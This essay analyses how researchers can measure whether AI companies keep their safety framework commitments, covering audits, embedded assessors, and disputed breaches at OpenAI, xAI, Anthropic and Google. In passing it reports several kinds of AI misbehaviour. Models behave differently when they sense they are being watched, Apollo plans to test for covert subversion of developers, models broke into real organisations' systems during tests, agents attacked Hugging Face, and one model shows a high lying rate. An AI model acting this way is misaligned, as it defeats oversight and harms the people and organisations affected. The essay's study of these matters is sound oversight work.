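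AI models may react to being watched. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that leading models behave somewhat differently depending on who they believe is talking to them, as Krywko describes. They tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models' visible reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person, which makes the problem harder to spot. Chiodo recommends sampling what a model does when it does not seem to know it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this cannot reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so a review needs to sample ordinary use to measure what is normal and run deliberate tests to look for rare behaviour.

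### Reviewer, timing and disclosure

Nobody yet has all the skills that a compliance review needs. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of checking whether organisations follow rules and of handling confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. Organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, understand the models but, as of 2025, had never carried out a compliance review. Security auditors, consultants, law firms and firms that audit everyday uses of AI each have some of the skills. Legal privilege may encourage a company to be frank with a law firm, but could also keep the findings from everyone else.

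Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with a model-testing organisation for companies that want more than the minimum. However, the testers who know a company best often already work with it, and a reviewer who also earns fees from the company for testing its models has a reason not to upset it.

Reviews can be ad hoc, held at fixed intervals, or triggered by an event such as a release. A company that can choose the date of its review may wait until it expects to pass. Fixed dates prevent that, but they encourage companies to take extra care just before a review, which Homewood and colleagues call "review-time behavior". Extra care is most useful just before a release, which is an advantage of event-based reviews. However, these reviews still leave long gaps without checks, and companies are likely to resist a review that could delay a launch. Homewood and colleagues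 recommend a review every twelve months for all but the least ambitious companies. An annual review that samples from the whole year, plus a short check before each major release, would cover most of the weaknesses.

A company can keep the review secret, announce that it took place, or publish a summary or a full report. Staff may speak more freely if the review is secret. The nuclear power operators' industry association reviews plants in confidence, although a plant may disclose that a review took place. For a researcher measuring fidelity, however, an announcement without details is almost useless. "An independent firm has reviewed our compliance" would be true whether the firm just read the organisation chart or spent three months examining logs. At a minimum, the reviewer should publish which items they checked, what evidence they used and what the company declined to show them.

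### Four levels of assurance

A standard scale would make such statements easier to compare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system | Starting point for all frontier AI |
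| 2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier |
| 3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions | Not yet feasible |

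Nobody can currently carry out an audit that would catch a company determined to deceive its auditors. Even at level 2, a report that finds no breach depends partly on trusting the company, so a researcher should record the level next to every result. A finding that a company broke a commitment can be convincing at any level, because a company that deceives its auditors would normally do so to hide a breach.

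The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose go further than compliance reviews, because the auditor also judges the company's practices against regulations and industry best practice, so they cover some of what is called adequacy here. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. An auditor's finding in June that a filter worked on one model shouldn't count for the model that replaced it in September. The proposal's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get work from it, so it is not disinterested. But they list their affiliations and also call for an official body to supervise auditors.

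### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Plants customarily chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, conducted with the regulator.

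The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways. Each plant got an auditor at random instead of choosing one. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent technicians remeasured the same pollutants at a random share of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings. The other plants stayed in the old system.

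Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59 per cent exceeded it in repeat measurements. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The plants responded by polluting less, and those that had polluted most made the largest cuts. Because assignment was random, these results are hard to explain by anything other than the change of system.

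The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. A second technician could also show that a reading was wrong by measuring the smoke from the same chimney, but AI reviewers have no measurement that can settle whether a company has "sufficiently minimised" a risk. In AI reviews, repeat checks would work well for items that time stamps can settle, but badly for items that need judgement.

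Some of the changes would be easy to copy. Companies could pay into a common fund that hires the auditors, and a second reviewer could repeat a random share of the first one's checks. Assigning auditors at random is less practical, because only a few organisations are qualified and several already have ties to particular companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest substitutes, including standard contract terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods before anyone moves between an auditor and a company.

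An auditor who works for free still depends on the company for permission to come back. Auditors who share an office with the staff may also come to like them, which Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, described to Krywko as a recipe for "cultural capture".

### Anthropic's internal reports and outside reviewers

At the end of 2026, most of what the public knows about lapses at AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic has promised to investigate employees' reports that it may have broken its own policy. SB 53 now makes part of this a legal duty. It requires large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report dangers or violations of the law, to send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and to inform directors every quarter.

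The number of reports is a poor measure of compliance. A year without reports could mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody noticed a problem, or that people were afraid to report one. A reviewer can learn more by checking how the company handled each report, or by sending an agreed test report through the reporting channel and seeing who acts on it.

The lapses that Anthropic has disclosed, such as the late evaluations of 2024 and the missing filters of 2026, are credible, but we can't tell from them how many lapses nobody found. A method that ecologists use to count fish gives a rough estimate. Suppose employees report eight lapses in a year, and an outside reviewer who has not seen their reports finds six, including three that the employees reported. The employees caught half of the lapses that the reviewer found, so if they caught half of all lapses, the total is about 16. Together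 they found 11, which leaves about five undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because some lapses are harder than others for both employees and reviewers to notice.

Outside review at Anthropic has so far concentrated on its Risk Reports. METR's review of the February 2026 report covered the section on automated research, so it was not designed to find the missing biological weapons filters. Reviewers of a report also start from the facts the company put into it. Such reviews test the company's reasoning, but they do not replace a compliance review. By the time Homewood and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had both promised to commission a compliance review.

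In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could remove sensitive or proprietary information from their reports, but could not remove findings for being unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game". That seems too strong, because some details would help an attacker, but evaluators do need the right to say how much a redaction weakened their conclusions.

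### The White House deadlines

Six companies agreed to outside audits in the White House accord of September 2026, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, and the White House published them that evening, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

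| What each company has promised | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

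Most of these items are easy to check. For example, a signed contract would show that a company had hired an auditor on time. The last item is an optional promise, because a company can aim to hold a meeting and never hold it. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every date in the table without being audited.

The accord also does not define what qualifications an auditor needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap matters because two companies could both report success, one after hiring a team with access to its logs and the other after hiring a consultant to read its policies.

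The deadlines add a risk because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to check. An auditor might help write those standards and then assess the company against them, which is close to a conflict that Desai warns about. A researcher who follows up in January should therefore ask for the auditor's contract, or at least its scope, and not just the auditor's name.

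### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has gone furthest in publicly describing its arrangements. In September 2026 it set out the areas and principles it wants outside assessors to work to. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), these include time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This delay protects the public from attackers who would exploit an unfixed flaw, but it also means that a published report may describe the company as it is after the fix. Assessors should report when they found each problem and when it was fixed.

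On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The details below come from that announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from the assessors' statements.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
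| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets the priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, unpaid, with a public report |

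The assessors will study how models behave and how well OpenAI tests and monitors them. This work bears on some items in OpenAI's frameworks, but it is not a compliance review, and nobody has asked the assessors to check the frameworks item by item. Their access can still produce evidence that outsiders could not get. In October, for example, METR reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents had gaps in coverage.

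Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. It can also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's Board, which will receive the full report. The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit, since outsiders know least about those models.

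The pilot also gives less access than OpenAI first promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of that, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

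### The dispute over Apollo's access

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it planned to investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the researchers who could explain them.

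By early December the two sides disagreed publicly about what that meant. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that the company intended to give. He added that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision during the talks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo and wrote in a memo that OpenAI was offering too little access to assess the claims.

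The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Chen spoke of initial access and Meinke of the full scope, so OpenAI may have meant to start small and widen the access later. But in its November announcement, OpenAI described a first stage that covered several models and several kinds of record. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI is offering less than it announced even for that stage.

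With access to one part of one model's training, Apollo might be able to say something about whether that part rewarded subversion. It could not say whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, because that evidence is in the records of internal use. A report that found no problem would therefore support a much narrower claim than readers might assume.

For now, a researcher should score OpenAI's promise of access as unknown, because the talks continue and neither side has published the agreement. Apollo's reports should make the answer clearer, since OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. A restriction that could still matter a great deal is that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI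 formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

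## Judging alleged breaches and rewritten commitments

Few outsiders have the access needed for a compliance review, so most people who accuse a company of breaking its framework rely on published documents. Researchers can often settle part of an accusation from these documents if they judge each promise separately.

### From accusation to finding

1. Find the version in force on the date of the alleged breach. This can be harder than it sounds. OpenAI, for instance, allows itself 30 days after a material update to publish the changes, so outsiders may be quoting a text that it has already replaced.
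2. Quote the commitment word for word, including qualifiers such as "where appropriate", which are easily lost in a paraphrase.
3. Establish whether the trigger occurred. If it did not, there was nothing to breach.
4. List the evidence on both sides with its dates, and trace news reports and blog posts back to the company's own documents.
5. Record the company's answer, or note that it gave none. If somebody else defends the company, that belongs with the evidence, because it doesn't show how the company understood its own rule.
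6. Classify the result, using the table below.

| Finding | When to use it | Treatment in a fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The company did what it promised, but after the deadline | Unmet, with the length of the delay |
| Omitted | The trigger occurred and the company has not done what it promised | Unmet |
| Disputed in meaning | The main facts are clear, but the result depends on how one reads the words | One score for each reading |
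| Unproven | A fact that would decide the matter is not public | Unknown |

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times that year. It said OpenAI had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The relevant text is OpenAI's framework under that law, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it had published before all three releases.

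The framework's wording is weaker than Forlini's description of it. Forlini describes a commitment to assess every new model in four categories of risk and give it a tier from one to three in each. OpenAI has written no tiers for harmful manipulation, calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory, and says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". But it also says, without that qualifier, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It says it publishes details of its assessments at launch in system cards (the reports that accompany new models) "or in other reporting".

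OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular regulations. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the older framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks.

This is a reasonable answer for biological weapons, because Tiers 2 and 3 in the new document closely match the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in the old one, and a reader can convert one rating into the other. It is a poor answer for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk.

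The accusation therefore needs three separate findings. People disagree about whether the commitment's wording required OpenAI to publish tiers, and it is unproven whether OpenAI assigned them internally. The missing details on loss of control look like an omission, unless OpenAI put them under another heading or in a separate launch document, which anyone can check by reading what it published.

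An earlier dispute was also about wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model, according to Fortune (2026).

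In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's case, Gallagher notes that two outside commentators found the wording clear and that OpenAI has said it has no robust way to test for this kind of independence. The rule's meaning is therefore disputed, and even on OpenAI's reading it is unproven that the trigger did not occur. A clarification published at launch can't show how OpenAI understood the rule before it had the test results, but an internal memo dated before then could.

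### Grok 4 and the missing model card

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Eight days later there was still no system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked as last updated on 20 August. The card must therefore have appeared more than a week after the launch and no more than six weeks after it. A researcher would have recorded an omission in July and a delay in September, so every finding needs a date.

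It is less clear that xAI broke a promise. Nolan calls system cards an industry standard, but a company can fall short of a standard it never agreed to. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to be open about how they were carrying them out, but the commitments set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. xAI's own framework was still a draft, which Gallagher describes as mostly placeholders. The delay belongs in a comparison of companies' reporting habits, but it is weak evidence of a breach.

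Some critics made the more serious accusation that xAI had not tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities at all. The company said it had tested the model internally, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called the accusation "false", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. The accusation remains unproven. The model card contains test results, but they can't show that xAI tested the model before launch unless the tests are dated.

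The case against xAI is much stronger for a smaller model, Grok Code Fast 1. In August 2025 the company published a full framework that set a limit of 50 per cent on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, whose own model card gave a rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI's explanation, quoted in the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, was that the model was less capable than Grok 4 of assisting misuse, was meant for coding, and was unlikely to be widely used as a general assistant. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that carries out tasks by itself.

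This is an omission unless xAI's framework makes an exception for coding models. The company published both the limit and the result, and it explained why it released the model anyway, without claiming that the model had passed. Grok 4.1 Thinking, which xAI released later, narrowly met the limit with a score of 49 per cent.

### Anthropic's early release of Claude Mythos

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to publish a discussion of the risks whenever it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the date on both its *System Card* (2026) and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on LessWrong, argues that these documents came too late because Anthropic's launch partners had already been using the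 model for weeks.

One commenter argued that Mythos had not been publicly deployed, so the promise did not apply, because the general public could not use it even after the announcement. The best evidence against this reading is that Anthropic cited the rule on public deployment in the system card when it explained why it was publishing the discussion. According to the post, this implies that Anthropic regarded giving access to about 40 more organisations as a public deployment. If so, giving access to the launch partners would seem to count as one too. The commenter suggested that the system card passage might be left over from an earlier plan to release the model to everyone.

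The meaning of this accusation is disputed. On the stricter reading, the discussion was a few weeks late, though the exact delay depends on when the partners got access. Anthropic also changed the version in force during this period by publishing version 3.1 on 2 April.

The post raises a second possible breach. Anthropic had promised to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Staff began using Mythos on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. Anthropic later described one type of risk from the model as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It would have missed the deadline only if it had decided by about 8 March that this increase was significant. The second breach is unproven, because nobody outside Anthropic knows whether or when it decided this, and the policy set no deadline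 for deciding.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. The commenter who defended it does not work there, so his argument can't be taken as the company's answer. According to the post, the possible breach has little direct bearing on catastrophic risk, but it is a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist.

### Google's update to Deep Think

Google has promised to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent, according to Gallagher. Comparing it with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer, because the mode itself may raise the score, but the gap is so large that the update probably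 met Google's condition for re-evaluation.

Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. When asked again, Google added that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

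If she is right, Google's first answer was misleading. But Google may still have kept its promise, because the commitment she quotes is to carry out evaluations, and the company says it did. The accusation is unproven, and dated test records would settle it.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it first. Anthropic made the largest changes yet to its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The table draws on a comparison by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

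| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards kept risk acceptable | Wording removed | Weaker |
| Automated AI research | A model that could replace an entry-level researcher triggered a duty to explain how the risk had been made acceptable | The trigger is a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one, and the explanation is only a recommendation to the industry | Weaker |
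| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the industry | Weaker |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required, with an exception that depended on rivals | Required whatever rivals do | Firmer |
| Reporting | System cards | Regular Risk Reports as well, covering some internal models | Stronger |
| Better safeguards at a rival | No equivalent identified | A significant effort to match them if the cost is similar | New |

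The promise to pause had always been conditional. In the original policy, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". In the second version, it widened the exception to cover cases where a rival was about to reach one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI's researchers point out that many people nevertheless thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

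Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that its highest security level was not currently possible. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

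Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it. He wrote that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting a capability could mean a damaging delay. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But if a company decides for itself whether a burdensome commitment applies, its statement that the trigger has not occurred is weak evidence for anyone scoring fidelity.

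GovAI's researchers worried that without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought that a pause would have been a convincing signal to governments, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. In their view, Anthropic could have made more firm promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or Board approval for the most capable models. Gallagher goes further and accuses Anthropic of promising as little as it could under the law, because its separate compliance framework is much vaguer than its voluntary policy.

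GovAI's researchers viewed the new policy more favourably after looking at it more closely. They noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards, and they preferred an honest policy to promises that the company would not keep. Their favourable and unfavourable points are compatible. Removing a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep can raise fidelity, because the company's practice then matches its text more closely. It can also lower adequacy, because the text offers less protection to anyone who relies on it.

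Anthropic was not alone in retreating, since the *AI Safety Index* found softened pause pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta too.

### Adaptation and drift

Health researchers distinguish between adaptation and drift when a programme changes after it begins. Adaptation is a deliberate change to make the programme fit its setting, such as a clinic translating a course for patients into another language without changing the content. Drift is a gradual, unplanned departure from the design, such as a clinic dropping the last two sessions whenever staff are busy. An adaptation can still do harm if it removes a core part of the programme.

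In 2019 Shannon Wiltsey Stirman, Ana Baumann and Christopher Miller published FRAME, a scheme for recording changes to a programme. Researchers who use it note what changed, when, who made the decision and why, whether the change was planned, and whether it preserved the core of the programme. The same scheme would suit an AI company's framework, with one entry for each commitment the company adds, removes or rewords.

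Version 3.0 was an adaptation by this standard, since Anthropic planned, published and explained it. But it also affected a core part of the policy, the requirement to stop if safeguards were not ready. The contractor platforms that Anthropic found running without biological weapons filters look more like drift, since there is no sign that anyone decided to exempt them. OpenAI's clarification of February 2026 is harder to classify because it narrowed the apparent meaning of a rule without editing its text. A researcher who only compared versions of the framework would miss the change, so official interpretations need their own entries in the record.

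The date of a change can matter as much as the reason for it. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos the day version 3.0 of its safety policy took effect. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic would have had to consider whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. There is no evidence that Anthropic timed the rewrite to avoid that question, and a revision this large probably took months. Dated drafts would show whether the company chose the new threshold before it knew what Mythos could do.

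### Scoring against the old and new text

Suppose a company keeps eight of its ten commitments, breaks the other two and then deletes them. It scores 80 per cent against the old text (8/10) and 100 per cent against the new one (8/8). Publishing only the second figure would reward the company for deleting the commitments it broke.

Even two scores can fail to reflect a deletion. If nothing had yet triggered the two deleted commitments, they would not count in either score, and the company would get 100 per cent on both. The promise to pause may well never have been triggered, because Anthropic never announced that the conditions for a pause had been met. A researcher should also report retention, the share of the old commitments that are still in force.

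| What the company does | Score against new text | Score against old text | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks two of ten commitments and leaves the text alone | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Breaks two and deletes them | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Breaks two, deletes them, then adds five easy ones and keeps those | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Keeps eight and deletes two that nothing had triggered | 100% | 100% | 80% |

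A low score against the old text shows how far the company's conduct has moved from what it once promised. It does not imply a breach, since a company can only breach the version in force at the time. The researcher should fix the old version in advance, for example as the one in force when the study begins, so that nobody can choose a version to make the company look better or worse.

One way to judge a rewritten commitment is to count it as retained only if a company that kept the new version would necessarily have kept the old one. Anthropic's threshold for automated research would not count as retained, because a model might be able to replace an entry-level researcher (the old threshold) long before it could double the pace of AI progress (the new one). This rule also penalises sensible changes, such as replacing a test that every new model passes. The company's reasons should appear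 beside the retention figure so that readers can discount such cases.

### Verifying compliance in California

In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment study of California's AI safety law, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step. But they write that the state still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI systems and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors to the study have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or California's emergency services office.

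The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier draft of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The complaint about OpenAI's risk tiers took the route ARI predicted. It began with a nonprofit comparing published documents and reached the public through a magazine.

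Even California's Attorney General may struggle to get evidence. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when AI agents running on its experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than published material and a few dozen redacted communications. These are one side's claims, so a researcher should record the breach as unproven.

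The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not its AI safety law. It would be difficult to base such a case on the Frontier Governance Framework alone, because OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessments to released models, and to internal models only "in some cases". An experimental model may therefore fall outside them.

California's legislature has since passed another bill, SB 813, under which the state would certify independent verifiers by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). Certification would help establish who is qualified, but someone would still have to pay for the work. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of AI model credits, which OpenAI supplied.

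## Choosing outcomes that could show a benefit

A company can keep every commitment in its framework without making anyone safer. To find out whether keeping them helps, researchers need an outcome that would change if the framework worked and that they can measure within a few years. They can't measure the most important outcome, preventing a catastrophe, in that time.

### The chain from a framework to less harm

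The logic model of a safety framework has five links, from the first test to less harm. Each link has an outcome that a researcher could measure.

| Link | Measurable outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation done | Share of models that had every promised test before anyone began using them | A feeble test counts as much as a thorough one |
| Danger noticed | Share of known dangers, including flaws that outside testers planted, that the company's tests caught | Nobody can count the dangers that everyone missed |
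| Safeguard applied | Share of accounts and platforms where the promised filter was on | The filter may not work |
| Safeguard holds | Hours a skilled attacker needs to get past it | Depends on who attacks |
| Harm avoided | Serious incidents per unit of use | Few events, and the count depends on who is looking |

The early links are easier to measure, and existing indices concentrate on them. Most indicators in the *AI Safety Index* concern what companies do or disclose. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute added one on major safety incidents, but it assesses how companies handle harms linked to their systems, not how often those harms occur. Data on the last link are limited. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of AI-assisted fraud and blackmail, but little systematic evidence on how common or severe they are.

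It is harder to measure whether a company notices danger than whether it ran a test, but two sources of evidence are useful. One is an outside expert's judgement of whether the company's reasoning supports its conclusion. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR, in its original review, did not think the report adequately supported this. The other source is later incidents, which can reveal dangers the company missed. During security tests in 2026, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations, and Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

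### Why catastrophe cannot be the outcome

Suppose twelve companies follow their frameworks for three years and none of them causes a catastrophe. That is 36 company-years without an event. To see what this rules out, let p be each company's chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The chance of seeing none in n company-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

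(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With no catastrophes in 36 company-years (twelve companies over three years), the statistical rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 8 per cent a year for each company. At that rate the twelve companies would together cause roughly one catastrophe a year, so three years without one rule out very little. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe.

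Comparing two groups is harder still. If companies without frameworks have an annual rate p₁ and companies with them have p₂, the number of company-years needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the study's "power"). If frameworks cut the annual rate of catastrophes from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, each group needs about 4,700 company-years. With twenty companies in each group, the study would last 235 years, and the companies would cause about 70 catastrophes in that time.

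The same formula shows how much easier common events are to study. In each row below, the framework halves the annual chance of an event.

| Without a framework | With one | Company-years needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 40% | 20% | 80 |
| 80% | 40% | 20 |

These figures assume that each company-year is independent. If several companies share a supplier whose mistake affects them all, their incidents provide less information than the same number of independent incidents, so a study needs more of them.

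People still find periods without incidents reassuring. In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is some evidence, especially with a great many users, and METR had other grounds for its conclusion. But the rule of three applies to conversations as well as weeks. If 100 million conversations pass without a major incident, the upper limit is three per 100 million, so the next 100 million could still include three.

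### How surrogate outcomes mislead

A surrogate outcome is an easily measured result that researchers use in place of the harm they want to reduce. Doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes, for example, because it changes within weeks. A surrogate is useful only if a treatment that improves it also reduces the harm.

A surrogate measure can improve while the outcome it stands in for gets worse. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s gave many of them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly assigned them to one of two such drugs or a placebo. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo, which is more than twice the rate.

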